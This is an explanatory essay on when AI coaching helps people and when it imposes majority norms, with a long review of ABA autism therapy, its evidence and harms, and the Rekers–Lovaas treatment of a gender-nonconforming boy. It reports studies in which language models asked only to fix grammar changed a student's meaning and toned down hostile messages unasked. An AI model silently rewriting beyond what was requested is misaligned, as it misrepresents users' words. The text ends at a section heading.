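# When AI assistants should help people change themselves, and when that imposes majority norms

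## Background: coaching by AI assistants and the dispute over autism therapy

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational systems built on large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce text of their own. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People use them to look things up and to write code, but also to change themselves: to sound more polite, to get through an interview, to drop a habit. Such help can serve the person who asks for it. It can also press that person toward a majority norm, a standard of behaviour that most people in a setting follow and expect, whether or not anything justifies it. Six requests show the range:

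- An employee pastes in an email to a colleague and asks for a less blunt version.
- A job applicant wants to practise small talk before an interview.
- An office worker asks how to stop flapping their hands at work.
- A speaker with a regional or foreign accent wants to lose it.
- A user asks for help to stop being attracted to the same sex.
- A parent asks for a programme that will make their autistic child hold eye contact.

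Only the parent is asking for someone else to change. All six requests involve a majority norm, but that does little to show whether an assistant should help, since majority norms include both not insulting colleagues and keeping one's hands still.

### What an assistant does when it coaches

Coaching is advice, practice, feedback or rewriting meant to change how a person behaves or communicates. The job applicant could use all four. She can ask what interviewers like to chat about in the first two minutes, have the assistant play the interviewer while she answers, and then ask how her answers came across. She can also paste in her thank-you note for afterwards and get back a smoother version, without necessarily learning how to write one herself.

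Some developers build these steps into tools for a particular group. *SocialWise* (Tang, 2026) describes a prototype for autistic people that runs in a web browser. The user picks a scenario, such as ordering food or joining a group, and practices it with a language model by text or voice. The program then gives feedback on tone and engagement and suggests other phrasings.

Many people use a general assistant. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT by people who identified themselves as autistic. One poster wanted to tell a colleague that three messages in a week had produced only a vague reply about "later", while the end users were furious. ChatGPT reworded this to say that the poster's own segment was functioning correctly and that the colleague would need to take the lead. Users also pasted in confusing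 messages to find out what the sender meant. The posts come from people who chose to discuss the matter in public, so they show what kinds of use exist but not how common each one is.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than a billion and lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. In two-thirds of writing requests, people want ChatGPT to modify, edit or translate their own text, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, which draws on data up to mid-2025. In that data, 1.9% of messages, or some 47 million a day, concerned relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a wider category and found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of a large sample of conversations.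 Three-quarters of those conversations were about health, careers, relationships or money.

### How a norm nobody chose could reach the user

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large body of text, so what is common in that text becomes likely in its output. If most of the interview advice there is to make eye contact, the model will tend to repeat it when asked about interviews, even to a candidate who finds eye contact painful.

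Developers then adjust the model, and one widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and training pushes the assistant toward answers with a high predicted score. In the standard version every answer has a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

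$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which sets out the statistics of the method, notes that using one *r* for everybody treats all raters as sharing a single preference mechanism, when real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the softened email and 30 prefer the blunt one, the fitted scores differ by ln(70/30), about 0.85, in favour of softening. Training that pushes hard enough toward high scores will then produce the softened email nearly every time, even for users who would have preferred the blunt one, though nobody decided that those users should write softly. Researchers have proposed relaxing the assumption of a single preference mechanism by fitting reward models to individual raters or subgroups.

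There is also some doubt about what the ratings measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an answer on the spot, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters are mostly paid workers inside managed production systems, whose working conditions can shift what they reward. So a norm learned from these ratings may reflect the answers a contractor's staff happened to give, rather than the views of a majority.

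Some of the training uses AI graders instead of human raters. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic had one instance of the model grade another's answers against the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Someone other than the user chose the norms taught this way.

Two experiments on rewriting suggest that AI models do push people's writing toward a common norm. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while all three companies' models made large changes in roughly the same direction. Even when asked only to fix grammar, the models altered the meaning. One student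 had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient implementation that the student never wrote. The study covered only one essay topic. The edited essays also ended up unlike any of the human ones, which looks more like a house style produced by training than the taste of most writers.

*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests a case closer to the blunt email. The study gave four small open models thousands of human messages with the instruction "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." It then measured how well a trained model, acting as the reader, could still tell the hostile and rude messages from the mild ones. For every tenth of the words that a polishing model changed, the reader lost about 10% of the signal for hostility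 and 8% for rudeness, but under 1% for irony, empathy or topic, even though the instruction had not mentioned politeness. The loss varied by model, and one of the four changed only a tenth of the words and kept nearly all of every signal. All four are far smaller than commercial assistants, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

An AI assistant can affect a large share of all writers, far more than a human editor with a fixed taste. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models a population of writers who adapt to an assistant. It focuses on two choices the assistant's developers make: whether to give everyone the same model or each person a personalised one, and whether to let the writers' assisted text shape the model's later behaviour.

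### Autism and the models of disability

The longest-running dispute over this sort of help concerns autism. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Autism* (2025), describes autism as a diverse group of conditions related to the development of the brain. Autistic people have some degree of difficulty with social interaction and communication. They may also find it hard to switch between activities, and they may focus closely on details or react unusually to sounds, textures and other sensations. Many stim, which means they make repeated movements or sounds, such as hand-flapping, to regulate themselves.

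The WHO estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide was autistic in 2021, but notes that some well-controlled studies give much higher figures. *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, by Shaw, Williams and colleagues, reports a rate of 1 in 31 among eight-year-olds at 16 US sites in 2022.

Some autistic people live independently, and others need care all their lives. Of the children in the American count whose records included information on cognitive ability, 39.6% had an intellectual disability. Some clinicians and families use the term "profound autism" for people whose everyday functioning is far below what is typical for their age and who either have an IQ under 50 or speak little or not at all. Nearly 17% of autistic eight-year-olds in the United States meet that description, according to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines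 with new definition* (2026). The previous official estimate was 27%, and at least part of the drop is due to a more precise definition.

People also disagree about how to label and define autism. Kapp (2023), in *Profound Concerns about "Profound Autism"*, objects that the label "profound autism" underrates people who speak little, since they can communicate, especially with a responsive partner, and can speak up for themselves. Carey (2026), in *Has autism spectrum become too wide?*, reported a pioneering psychologist's call to overhaul the definition of autism. A claim about "autistic people" may therefore be true of an engineer who wants help with emails but not of a child with no speech, or the reverse.

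Much of the disagreement over how to help goes back to two accounts of disability. Both distinguish impairment, a limit in how a body or mind functions, from disability, the disadvantage that the person lives with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* uses these terms to tell the accounts apart. On the medical model, the disadvantage follows from the impairment, and the natural remedy is to treat the person. On the social model, much of the disadvantage comes from surroundings that other people built for a different body or mind, and the remedy is to change the surroundings. For example, a wheelchair user needs a ramp, and a job candidate who freezes during small talk might need an interviewer who skips it. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis*, which comes from the profession that provides much of the therapy in dispute, stresses that the social model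 does not deny that impairments exist.

The medical model depends on a standard of normal functioning, which people can revise. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that no general concept of disability existed until nineteenth-century scientists began to sort human variation into the normal and the deviant.

Neurodiversity is the view that conditions such as autism are natural human variation and not only disorders to be treated. *Comparing to a Neurotypical Norm Is Normal in Autistic Language and Communication*, a review of research practice, traces the idea to online autistic communities of the 1990s, whose members felt that research about autism left them out. On this view, no type of brain is the correct one, although society favours some. "Neurotypical" is the usual word for people of the favoured type.

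Critics, many of them parents of children who need constant care, answer that such a child would face severe difficulties in even the most accommodating society, and that describing autism as natural variation can obscure this. Ari Ne'eman, a founder of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, has proposed deciding trait by trait, treating what is harmful in itself, such as self-injury or epilepsy, and leaving alone harmless traits such as most stimming. *Neurodiversity and Autism Intervention* accepts that many autism therapies grew out of the medical model, but argues that some newer behavioural therapies can serve goals that autistic people set for themselves.

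The same split exists among AI tools. *NeuroBridge* (2025) criticizes most language-model aids for autistic users because they promote adaptation to dominant social norms, and describes a system that instead helps neurotypical people understand autistic ways of communicating. The split can also arise when no one has a disability. When a listener struggles with an accent, the speaker could change how they talk, or the listener could get used to it.

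### Why autism therapy is a useful test case

Applied behavior analysis (ABA) is a family of therapies, widely used with autistic children, that change behaviour by controlling its triggers and consequences. Its critics object most to compliance-based therapy, which rewards a child for following instructions and treats refusal as a behaviour to reduce. The dispute is relevant here because people have spent decades debating the same question that assistants now raise, drawing on outcome studies and on the accounts of adults who had the therapy as children. Therapy mostly goes to young children at someone else's request. In the American data the median age at first diagnosis was 47 months, which is too young to set one's own treatment goals. Most people who ask an assistant for coaching, by contrast, are asking for themselves, and they can ignore the answer or end the conversation. A harm that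 depends on a child's inability to refuse may not arise when an adult wants help softening an email. That difference disappears when a parent asks for an eye-contact programme, because the assistant would then be helping to design a therapy for a child who is not in the conversation.

Whether coaching serves a person or imposes a norm depends on who consented to it, whose goal it pursues, and how it changes that person's later wishes. A single request can be acceptable on one of these counts and doubtful on another. A parent can legally consent to an eye-contact programme, but the goal may be the parent's alone, and the child may not be willing to take part. The speaker who wants to lose an accent consents and states the goal, but may have that goal only because employers keep turning them down. The employee with the blunt email may be clear about both their consent and their goal, yet find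 after a year of softened drafts that they no longer want to write any other way.

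## Compliance: how behavioural autism therapy works and what it achieves

Behaviour therapists have for decades written the kind of eye-contact programme that a parent might ask an assistant for. Their method rests on operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a behaviour make it more or less common. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (Leaf, Cihon and colleagues, 2021), a defence of the therapy written mainly by its practitioners, defines the main tools by their effects. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes a behaviour more likely, such as a favourite television show after homework. Punishment is any consequence, painful or not, that makes a behaviour less likely, such as a mild "no" after a wrong sum, if the wrong answer then becomes rarer. Extinction means withholding a reward that used to follow the behaviour, as when a teacher stops paying attention to tantrums.

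### One trial, step by step

The most structured form of ABA is discrete trial training. The therapist splits a skill into small pieces and drills each piece in short, repeated rounds. Suppose a child is learning to pick out a ball by name:

1. The therapist puts a ball and a cup on the table and gives an instruction: "Touch ball."
2. Before the child can go wrong, the therapist prompts, perhaps by guiding the child's hand to the ball.
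3. The child touches the ball, with or without help.
4. The therapist at once gives a reward, such as praise and a piece of a snack. After a wrong answer or none, the reward stays away and the therapist tries again, usually with more help.
5. Over many rounds the therapist fades the prompt, from a guided hand to a nudge at the elbow to a glance at the ball, until the child responds to the words alone.

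The same steps can teach speech. A therapist first rewards any sound, then only sounds closer and closer to the word. *Social Validity of Pivotal Response Treatment for Young Autistic Children* (Schuck, Dwyer and colleagues, 2022) describes pivotal response treatment, a looser version in which the child picks the activity and the reward is whatever the child was after. For example, when a boy reaches toward a kitchen counter, the adult says "up?" and lifts him once he produces something like "uhh". Pivotal response treatment belongs to a newer group of therapies, naturalistic developmental behavioural interventions (NDBIs), which build the teaching into play and daily routines.

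To teach a child to sit still, the therapist rewards five seconds in the chair, then ten, then a minute. To stop hand-flapping, the therapist can reward the child for resting their hands in their lap, since they can't flap at the same time. Ignoring the flapping often does little, because the child usually gets the reward from the movement itself, not from attention. That helps explain why therapists have also used reprimands and physical blocking. The procedure is the same whether or not the new behaviour is useful to the child, so someone has to judge its usefulness beforehand.

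Every round of the drill starts with an instruction, so a child who ignores instructions will learn little from it, and therapists often teach instruction-following first. If crying has got the child out of tasks before, the therapist may use escape extinction, which means keeping the demand in place so that crying no longer ends it. But crying or shoving the table may be the only way a child with no speech can refuse. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* warns that persisting until the child gives in may build "an overly rigid repertoire of compliance with adult demands".

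### Lovaas's experiment

ABA owes much of its standing in autism treatment to a single experiment. *Behavioral Treatment and Normal Educational and Intellectual Functioning in Young Autistic Children* (Lovaas, 1987) reported on a project that Lovaas started at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1970. He enrolled children under four and excluded those with the lowest mental ages, about 15% of the children referred to him.

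Nineteen children had one-to-one treatment for an average of 40 hours a week over two years or more. Student therapists worked with them at home, at school and in the community, and their parents learned the methods too, so that treatment could fill nearly all of a child's waking hours. One control group of 19 children had ten hours a week or less. Another research team had followed the 21 children in the second control group, who had no contact with the project.

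The goals for the first year included reducing stimming and aggression, building compliance with simple requests and teaching imitation. Language and play with other children followed in the second year, then emotional expression and early schoolwork. The therapists responded to stimming and aggression by ignoring the behaviour, using time-out and teaching more acceptable behaviour. As a last resort, they shouted "no" or slapped the child on the thigh.

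By the age of six or seven, nine of the 19 treated children (47%) had passed an ordinary first grade and scored in the normal range on an IQ test, with an average of 107. One of the 40 control children did the same. Of the other treated children, eight were in classes for children with language delays and two were in classes for autistic children with severe intellectual disabilities. The treated group's average IQ was 83, against 52 and 58 in the two control groups. Lovaas wrote that school staff described the nine as "indistinguishable from their normal friends", a phrase that critics of ABA have quoted ever since. McEachin, Smith and Lovaas followed up with the children in 1993, at an average age of eleven and a half. The treated group had kept its lead, and eight of the nine still scored like average children on tests of intelligence and everyday skills.

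The results impressed people partly because earlier follow-ups of autistic children had been so bleak, but the study's design leaves room for doubt. Parents had protested against random assignment, so Lovaas put each child in the intensive group unless he was short of staff at the time. He argued that staffing was unrelated to what the children were like. The first control group and the treated group did match on most measures taken before treatment, although the control children started treatment six months older on average. With only 19 children in each group, these comparisons could easily have missed a difference that mattered. The results also exclude two families who left the intensive group early. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate only to 43%, so the dropouts are a smaller problem than the lack of random assignment.

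In 1989, Schopler, Short and Mesibov published a critique in the same journal that questioned the choice of children, the control group and the measures of success, which were IQ and school placement. The IQ tests are stronger evidence because the examiners did not know which group a child was in. School placement is weaker evidence because the project worked hard to get children into ordinary preschools, sometimes by withholding the diagnosis. If people at a preschool found out that a child was autistic, the project encouraged a move to another where nobody knew. School staff did make the later placements, however. Neither measure could show whether a child was happy or what the treatment had been like.

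The slaps also make the 47% figure harder to apply today. In a side experiment with eight of the children, therapists first used rewards alone, then added the shouted "no" and the occasional slap for stimming, aggression and noncompliance. Progress was small and unstable with rewards alone, and unwanted behaviour fell suddenly once the punishments began. Lovaas thought it unlikely that anyone could replicate his results without them. Most practitioners have since given up hitting children, so his success rate can carry over to what therapists now offer only if he was wrong about why the treatment worked. Schuck and colleagues write that nobody has replicated such dramatic results, though Leaf and colleagues count several later studies as replications.

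### What better trials show

The broadest check on this research is a series of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The first, *Project AIM* (Sandbank and colleagues, 2020), covered 6,240 children up to the age of eight. Behavioural therapy had significant benefits when the team pooled every kind of controlled study. When they kept only randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance, significant benefits remained only for NDBIs and for developmental therapies, which follow the child's lead through the usual sequence of early skills. Members of the team recalled in The Transmitter that they were disappointed to find too few high-quality studies of any therapy to compute reliable statistics.

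Their update, *Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)* (2023), covered 252 studies and 13,304 children. It measures benefits with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between the average scores of the treated and untreated children, divided by the spread of scores:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation and *J* is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. In randomised trials, behavioural therapy improved social-emotional or challenging behaviour by 0.58 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated child did better than about 72% of the untreated ones. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 (almost no benefit) to 1.06 (a very large one).

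When Sandbank's team counted only randomised trials, they found nine significant benefits across all types of therapy. Three remained after they excluded outcomes reported by parents or teachers, who usually know that the child has had the therapy and may see the improvement they hope for. After they also excluded results at high risk of bias from assessors who knew who had been treated, the only remaining benefit was that NDBIs produced a 0.30 reduction in the features used to diagnose autism. People who reject normalization doubt that even this is a benefit, since a child could score better on such a measure by looking less autistic.

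These numbers don't show that behavioural therapy fails. *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* (Penner, Zwaigenbaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of the two meta-analyses, and there is no estimate for behavioural therapy once parents' and teachers' reports are excluded, probably because there are too few trials. The estimates that remained after this exclusion barely changed; for NDBIs and social communication, for instance, the estimate went from 0.35 to 0.36. So the stricter filters removed some of the statistical power, the ability to detect a real benefit. Still, remarkably few trials of the best-known autism therapy pass an ordinary test of quality after more than fifty years of use.

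The evidence for the 40 hours is also weak. A Project AIM analysis of 144 studies, with 9,038 children, found no link between how much therapy children received and how much they benefited. Other meta-analyses did find a link, including a recent one that Penner and colleagues cite and several that Leaf and colleagues rely on. These mostly compare results across studies, and studies that offer more hours may differ in other ways, such as the age or ability of the children.

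Official advice has shifted too. *Should we change targets and methods of early intervention in autism* reported that British guidance judged the research too weak to recommend ABA, while recommendations in the United States, France and Canada were more favourable at the time. Penner and colleagues reviewed recent national guidelines from six countries, including the United States and Canada. All the guidelines set out principles for choosing support without recommending a particular treatment model.

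### Evidence of harm

Most trials were not set up to detect harm. Researchers connected with Project AIM reviewed 150 reports on early autism therapies of all kinds, and only 11 mentioned adverse events. Of the 54 studies that explained why families had dropped out, at least ten gave reasons that could count as adverse events. The 2023 meta-analysis concluded that harms were "possibly common" but too poorly monitored to weigh against the benefits.

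Researchers also often have a stake in the result. According to ACAMH's *Conflicts of interest are under-reported in autism early intervention research*, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues found at least one apparent conflict of interest in 70% of 150 reports and a complete declaration in 6%. Some trial results are never made public. The Transmitter's *Reporting bias widespread in early-childhood autism intervention trials* reports that only 64% of the registered trials a team examined had led to published papers, and 7% had posted results on the registry.

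Because trials have produced so little evidence, critics have relied on surveys and personal accounts. The most cited is Kupferstein's 2018 survey, which asked 460 people about ABA and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Of those who had been through ABA, 46% passed the threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder, a higher rate than among people who had received other therapies. Behaviour analysts reasonably criticised her methods in a rebuttal in the same journal. Kupferstein designed the questionnaire herself, and a questionnaire score is not a clinician's diagnosis. People who remember the therapy as traumatic also have more reason to answer a survey about trauma, so 46% can't be taken as the rate among everyone who had ABA. This kind of survey also can't separate the effects of therapy from those of bullying, or of whatever difficulties led the family to seek therapy, but the result does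 justify more rigorous research.

Interviews show what the harm might be. *Parent perspectives on services available to autistic children in Canada* (Caven, Hamdani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Anderson of seven autistic adults, aged 18 to 27, who had ABA as children. The participants named benefits, such as learning to communicate and to respect personal space. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* (Allen, Mellon and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of them called what they had gained the "gift of speech". But most described the experience as abusive or traumatic and blamed it for later mental illness and for falling behind at school. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is. But because one person can report both benefit and harm, it is hard to sort former clients into those the therapy helped and those it hurt.

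Several autistic writers blame the damage on compliance itself. Sparrow, quoted in *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis*, recalled repeatedly crying under pressure as a child and learning that only obedience would make it stop. Others fear that children who learn that refusal never works will be easier for abusers to exploit later. This is plausible, because escape extinction works by making refusal fail. No long-term study has compared later abuse rates between children who had this training and similar children who did not, so the size of the risk is unknown.

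### Which goals autistic adults accept

Few researchers had asked autistic people what therapy should aim for before *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions*, in which Baiden, Williams and colleagues (2024) asked 235 autistic adults, recruited online, to rate 19 goals and 22 practices from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Two of the researchers are autistic. To find participants, the team approached groups opposed to applied behaviour analysis (ABA) as well as groups for autistic behaviour analysts.

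| Goal for a child's therapy | Adults who agreed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing danger | 96.2% | 5.4 |
| Improving communication skills | 91.5% | 4.9 |
| Reducing self-injury | 90.9% | 5.1 |
| Increasing independence | 88.3% | 4.7 |
| Learning rules of interaction | 68.8% | 4.0 |
| Improving conversation ability | 63.6% | 3.9 |
| Reducing noncompliance | 26.8% | 2.4 |
| Increasing eye contact | 20.1% | 2.0 |
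| Reducing repetitive movements | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| Reducing fixations (intense interests) | 9.0% | 1.7 |

Almost two-thirds of these adults accepted work on conversation, which is roughly what the job applicant who practises small talk with an assistant wants. The group objected to goals whose main effect is to make a child look less autistic, such as eye contact, which the parent's programme teaches. But one in five accepted eye contact as a goal, so nobody can assume that a particular autistic person would refuse it.

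All but one respondent agreed that therapists should try to see the world from the child's perspective, and 95% wanted children who can communicate their needs to take a leading part in setting goals. Smaller majorities also wanted leading roles for parents (62%) and professionals (65%). More respondents supported rewards that follow naturally from the task, such as getting the ball after saying "ball" (62%), than supported sweets and stickers (35%). Only 13% wanted therapists to prioritise speech over other ways of communicating.

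The sample limits how widely these figures apply. Participants were 34 on average. A quarter had no formal diagnosis, and the rest had received theirs at an average age of about 25. Only 70 said they had received behavioural therapy as children, and the results were too uncertain to show whether that experience changed people's views. The online questionnaire also excluded many people with severe intellectual disabilities, who are among those most likely to receive intensive therapy. Caven and colleagues cite another survey in which parents, professionals and autistic adults all gave high priority to reducing behaviour by which children hurt themselves or others.

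Newer methods also drew mixed reactions. Schuck and colleagues showed autistic adults five clips, each under a minute, of young children in pivotal response treatment, without naming the therapy. Viewers liked it when adults followed the child's lead and rewarded attempts as well as correct answers, but they disliked the heavy emphasis on spoken words. In one clip, an adult wouldn't give a boy what he wanted because he made only the sound he usually used for everything.

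### The case for the defence

Leaf and colleagues answer the critics at length. Most of the group are behaviour analysts, and two worked for years on Lovaas's project, but it also includes parents and autistic people. They begin with the 1960s, when ABA arose and many autistic children faced a lifetime in an institution. Some spent all day in restraints to stop them injuring themselves. In one early success, therapists used rewards and extinction to teach a boy to wear his glasses, because he was at risk of losing his sight without them. Six months after the study, his mother reported that he still wore them, had stopped having tantrums and was talking more and more.

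Cases like his are the strongest argument for the defence. When a child is going blind, or refuses food to the point of malnutrition, waiting for agreement can do more harm than going ahead without it. In one study of four children with feeding disorders, rewards worked better combined with escape extinction than alone. Leaf and colleagues themselves limit the argument, saying that therapists may do better to avoid escape extinction with a healthy child who is merely a picky eater. By this reasoning, danger to the child justifies pressure that a wish for ordinary table manners would not.

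They also describe compliance and sitting as means to an end, since a child who can imitate, follow instructions and stay in a chair can go on to learn reading or cooking. They point out that ABA also teaches language, including sentences such as "I don't want to do that". This is a good answer to the charge that the therapy only teaches obedience, as long as the therapist stops when the child says this.

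The defence describes current use of punishment accurately but gives a less complete account of the past. Leaf and colleagues acknowledge that Lovaas used electric shocks in the 1960s, but say that he reserved them for life-threatening self-injury. By the early 1970s he had replaced them with a spank, which he gave up later in the decade, and rewards were meant to outnumber punishments by at least 100 to 1. Yet Lovaas's 1987 paper lists stimming and noncompliance among the reasons for a slap, and neither threatens a child's life. Shock has almost disappeared from the field, and the profession's main association opposes it. The known exception is the Judge Rotenberg Center, a residential institution in Massachusetts.

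Researchers still disagree about whether therapists should try to reduce stimming. Leaf and colleagues argue that therapists must prepare children for a world where people often react badly to it, and they cite reviews in which reductions in stimming accompanied gains in play, communication and schoolwork. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* counters that little or no research shows stimming to interfere with learning in ABA programmes, and that many autistic people say it helps them concentrate. Both claims could be true, since a child may play more after therapists reduce stimming even if stimming wasn't what prevented the play. Leaf and colleagues' first argument also raises the central question in the philosophical case against ABA, which is whether other people's reactions can justify changing the child.

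Leaf and colleagues are least convincing on harm. They write that no data link any number of hours of ABA to harmful results, and that reviews of stimming treatments report no abuse. Because so few trials record adverse events, this lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety. They call for long-term studies by people outside the profession, with evaluators who don't know the study's purpose. They also concede that published research has seldom involved autistic people in choosing goals.

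Many families want ABA. In an earlier Ontario survey cited by Caven and colleagues, 80% of parents would choose ABA for their child, against 58% each for speech therapy and occupational therapy. But in Caven and colleagues' own survey of 87 Canadian parents, ABA was the least acceptable of the three. On a scale from 0 to 64, its median acceptability score was 28, against 40 for occupational therapy and 41.5 for speech therapy. Even parents whose children had received ABA gave it only 30. The two surveys asked different questions, and a parent can choose a therapy while disliking much about it, particularly if the government or an insurer will pay only for that one. The 87 parents were also volunteers, and 12 were autistic themselves, so they may have been more critical than most.

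### Reform from inside the profession

Some behaviour analysts now accept much of the criticism and want to keep the science but change its goals, an approach they call neurodiversity-affirming. Allen and colleagues want therapists to stop recording an autistic child's "no" as noncompliance when the same word from anyone else would count as standing up for oneself. They also object that therapists may work to reduce hand-flapping, although nobody minds a colleague who taps a foot.

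*Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* turns such complaints into working rules. Therapists should start by assuming that stimming needs no treatment. If a child won't engage with a lesson, they should try several good rewards and a different task before they consider reducing the stimming, and even then only during lessons. They should not withhold a security blanket or a mother's comfort to use as a reward. They should ask whether they chose a goal mainly because the behaviour looks unusual. The most far-reaching change is assent-based practice, in which therapists treat a child's refusal as a reason to stop.

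The profession's rules have moved in the same direction, though not as far. Allen and colleagues report that until 2022 the ethics code for behaviour analysts mentioned dignity and respect only in connection with research. The current code makes compassion, dignity and respect a core principle for all work with clients. But in the United States, insurers pay for most ABA as medical treatment, which encourages therapists to describe a child in terms of deficits to correct.

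Some critics reject reform, arguing under the hashtag #YesAllABA that every version of the therapy is abuse. Some researchers would abolish all therapies that reward desired behaviour, including the naturalistic ones. That position is hard to reconcile with the support that Baiden and colleagues found for natural rewards and for teaching communication. But reformers have yet to show how widely practice has changed. Behaviour analysts rarely receive training in NDBIs. Of the 41 parents in Caven and colleagues' survey whose children had received ABA, 21 reported early intensive therapy, 12 discrete trials and only four an NDBI.

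## Normalization: the argument from autonomy and the replies

A therapist can give up punishment, reward the child with play, stop at the first "no", and still spend the hour teaching eye contact. Kinder methods don't settle whether eye contact is worth teaching. Critics who want to abolish ABA rather than reform it object mainly to its goals, which they criticize as normalization.

Writers use "normalization" in different senses. Nicolosi and Dillenburger (2025), defending ABA in *Neurodiversity*, use it for the idea that being neurotypical is better than being any other way. Thomas (2024), in *Why critical psychology and the neurodiversity movement need each other*, defines it far more widely, as the removal of all social and psychological irregularities and the production of "useful and docile subjects". The first definition describes a belief, which a therapist could hold without ever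 acting on it, and the second covers much of ordinary schooling. A narrower definition is more useful for judging a particular request. In this sense, normalization is changing a person so that they look or act like the majority, with that likeness as the goal.

The goal here is whatever counts as success, which may differ from the reason anyone had for starting. A mother may ask for an eye-contact programme because she is afraid her son will have no friends. If he makes friends without it and the programme carries on anyway, its goal was the likeness. The same lesson can have other goals, and one way to tell them apart is to ask whether anything else would do instead:

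| Kind of teaching | Goal of the eye-contact lesson | What would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a skill | The child can check whether a listener has heard | Tapping the listener's arm |
| Preventing danger | The child can tell whether a driver has seen them | Waiting for the signal at a crossing |
| Explaining a convention | A teenager knows that interviewers may read an averted gaze as evasive | Reading the same advice in a leaflet |
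| Normalization | The child holds a gaze for as long as other children do | Nothing |

Real lessons mix these goals, and one goal can turn into another. An adult might explain the interview convention to a teenager, who understands it but decides to look at the desk anyway. If the adult keeps correcting the teenager after that, the lesson has become normalization.

Nicolosi and Dillenburger think that critics have misread the notorious phrase "indistinguishable from peers". They write that it meant only that children had the life skills of others their age and could make friends and go to school unaided. This reading fits part of what Lovaas measured, since an IQ score and a place in an ordinary first grade do reflect abilities. But it doesn't explain why he made reducing stimming a goal for the first year, since a child who flaps his hands can still go to school unaided.

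### Rekers and Lovaas

Lovaas also applied his methods to a four-year-old boy whose supposed problem was that he behaved like a girl. In 1974 he and George Rekers, who had begun the work as his doctoral student, described the treatment in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, the field's main research journal. They called the boy Kraig, though his real name was Kirk Murphy.

*Child abuse doesn't belong in science* (Johnson, 2021) describes how adults rewarded Kirk for playing with toy soldiers and punished him for playing with dolls. At home, his parents praised him when he chose masculine toys, ignored him when he chose feminine ones and kept a tally of blue and red points. If he collected too many red points for acting in feminine ways, he lost blue points, went into time-out or got a spanking from his father. His brother remembered seeing Kirk's whole backside bruised. Rekers later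 wrote that the parents feared their son would grow up transsexual, transvestite or homosexual, and that the treatment was meant to prevent it. Kirk Murphy grew up to be gay and died by suicide in 2003. Nobody can trace his death to a single cause, and the objections to the treatment don't depend on showing that it caused his death.

Rekers and Lovaas gave four reasons for treating a boy for feminine behaviour. One, according to *The weight of harm*, was that other people respond to such behaviour in boys with "social isolation and ridicule". Lovaas also called gay or gender-nonconforming males "socially handicapped individuals", according to Xtra's *Why the 'treatment' of autism is a form of conversion therapy*. In *Disturbing Behaviours* (2018), Gibson and Douglas trace the overlap between this work and Lovaas's autism research. Leaf and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue for reducing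 stimming.

Some behaviour analysts objected at the time. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* recounts two critiques that the journal itself published. Nordyke and colleagues answered the four reasons one by one, and Winkler asked whether a therapist owes "first allegiance" to the client, to the therapist's own values or to prevailing social norms. The objectors included Donald Baer, who had helped write the founding statement of ABA in 1968.

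In 2020 the journal published a statement of concern but refused to retract the paper, because it found no clear evidence that the study had broken the ethical standards of its day. Johnson, a behaviour analyst, thinks the early objections provide that evidence. He adds that the American Psychiatric Association had already removed homosexuality from its manual of disorders in 1973.

Murphy's case undermines a common defence of therapy, that it is acceptable if the parents agree, the therapist hopes to spare the child ridicule and the behaviour changes. His parents agreed, his therapists cited ridicule, and the journal still regards the findings as valid. But sharing a founder with his treatment doesn't make ABA wrong. It isn't wrong, for example, to teach a child the word "ball" with the same kind of rewards.

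### The argument, premise by premise

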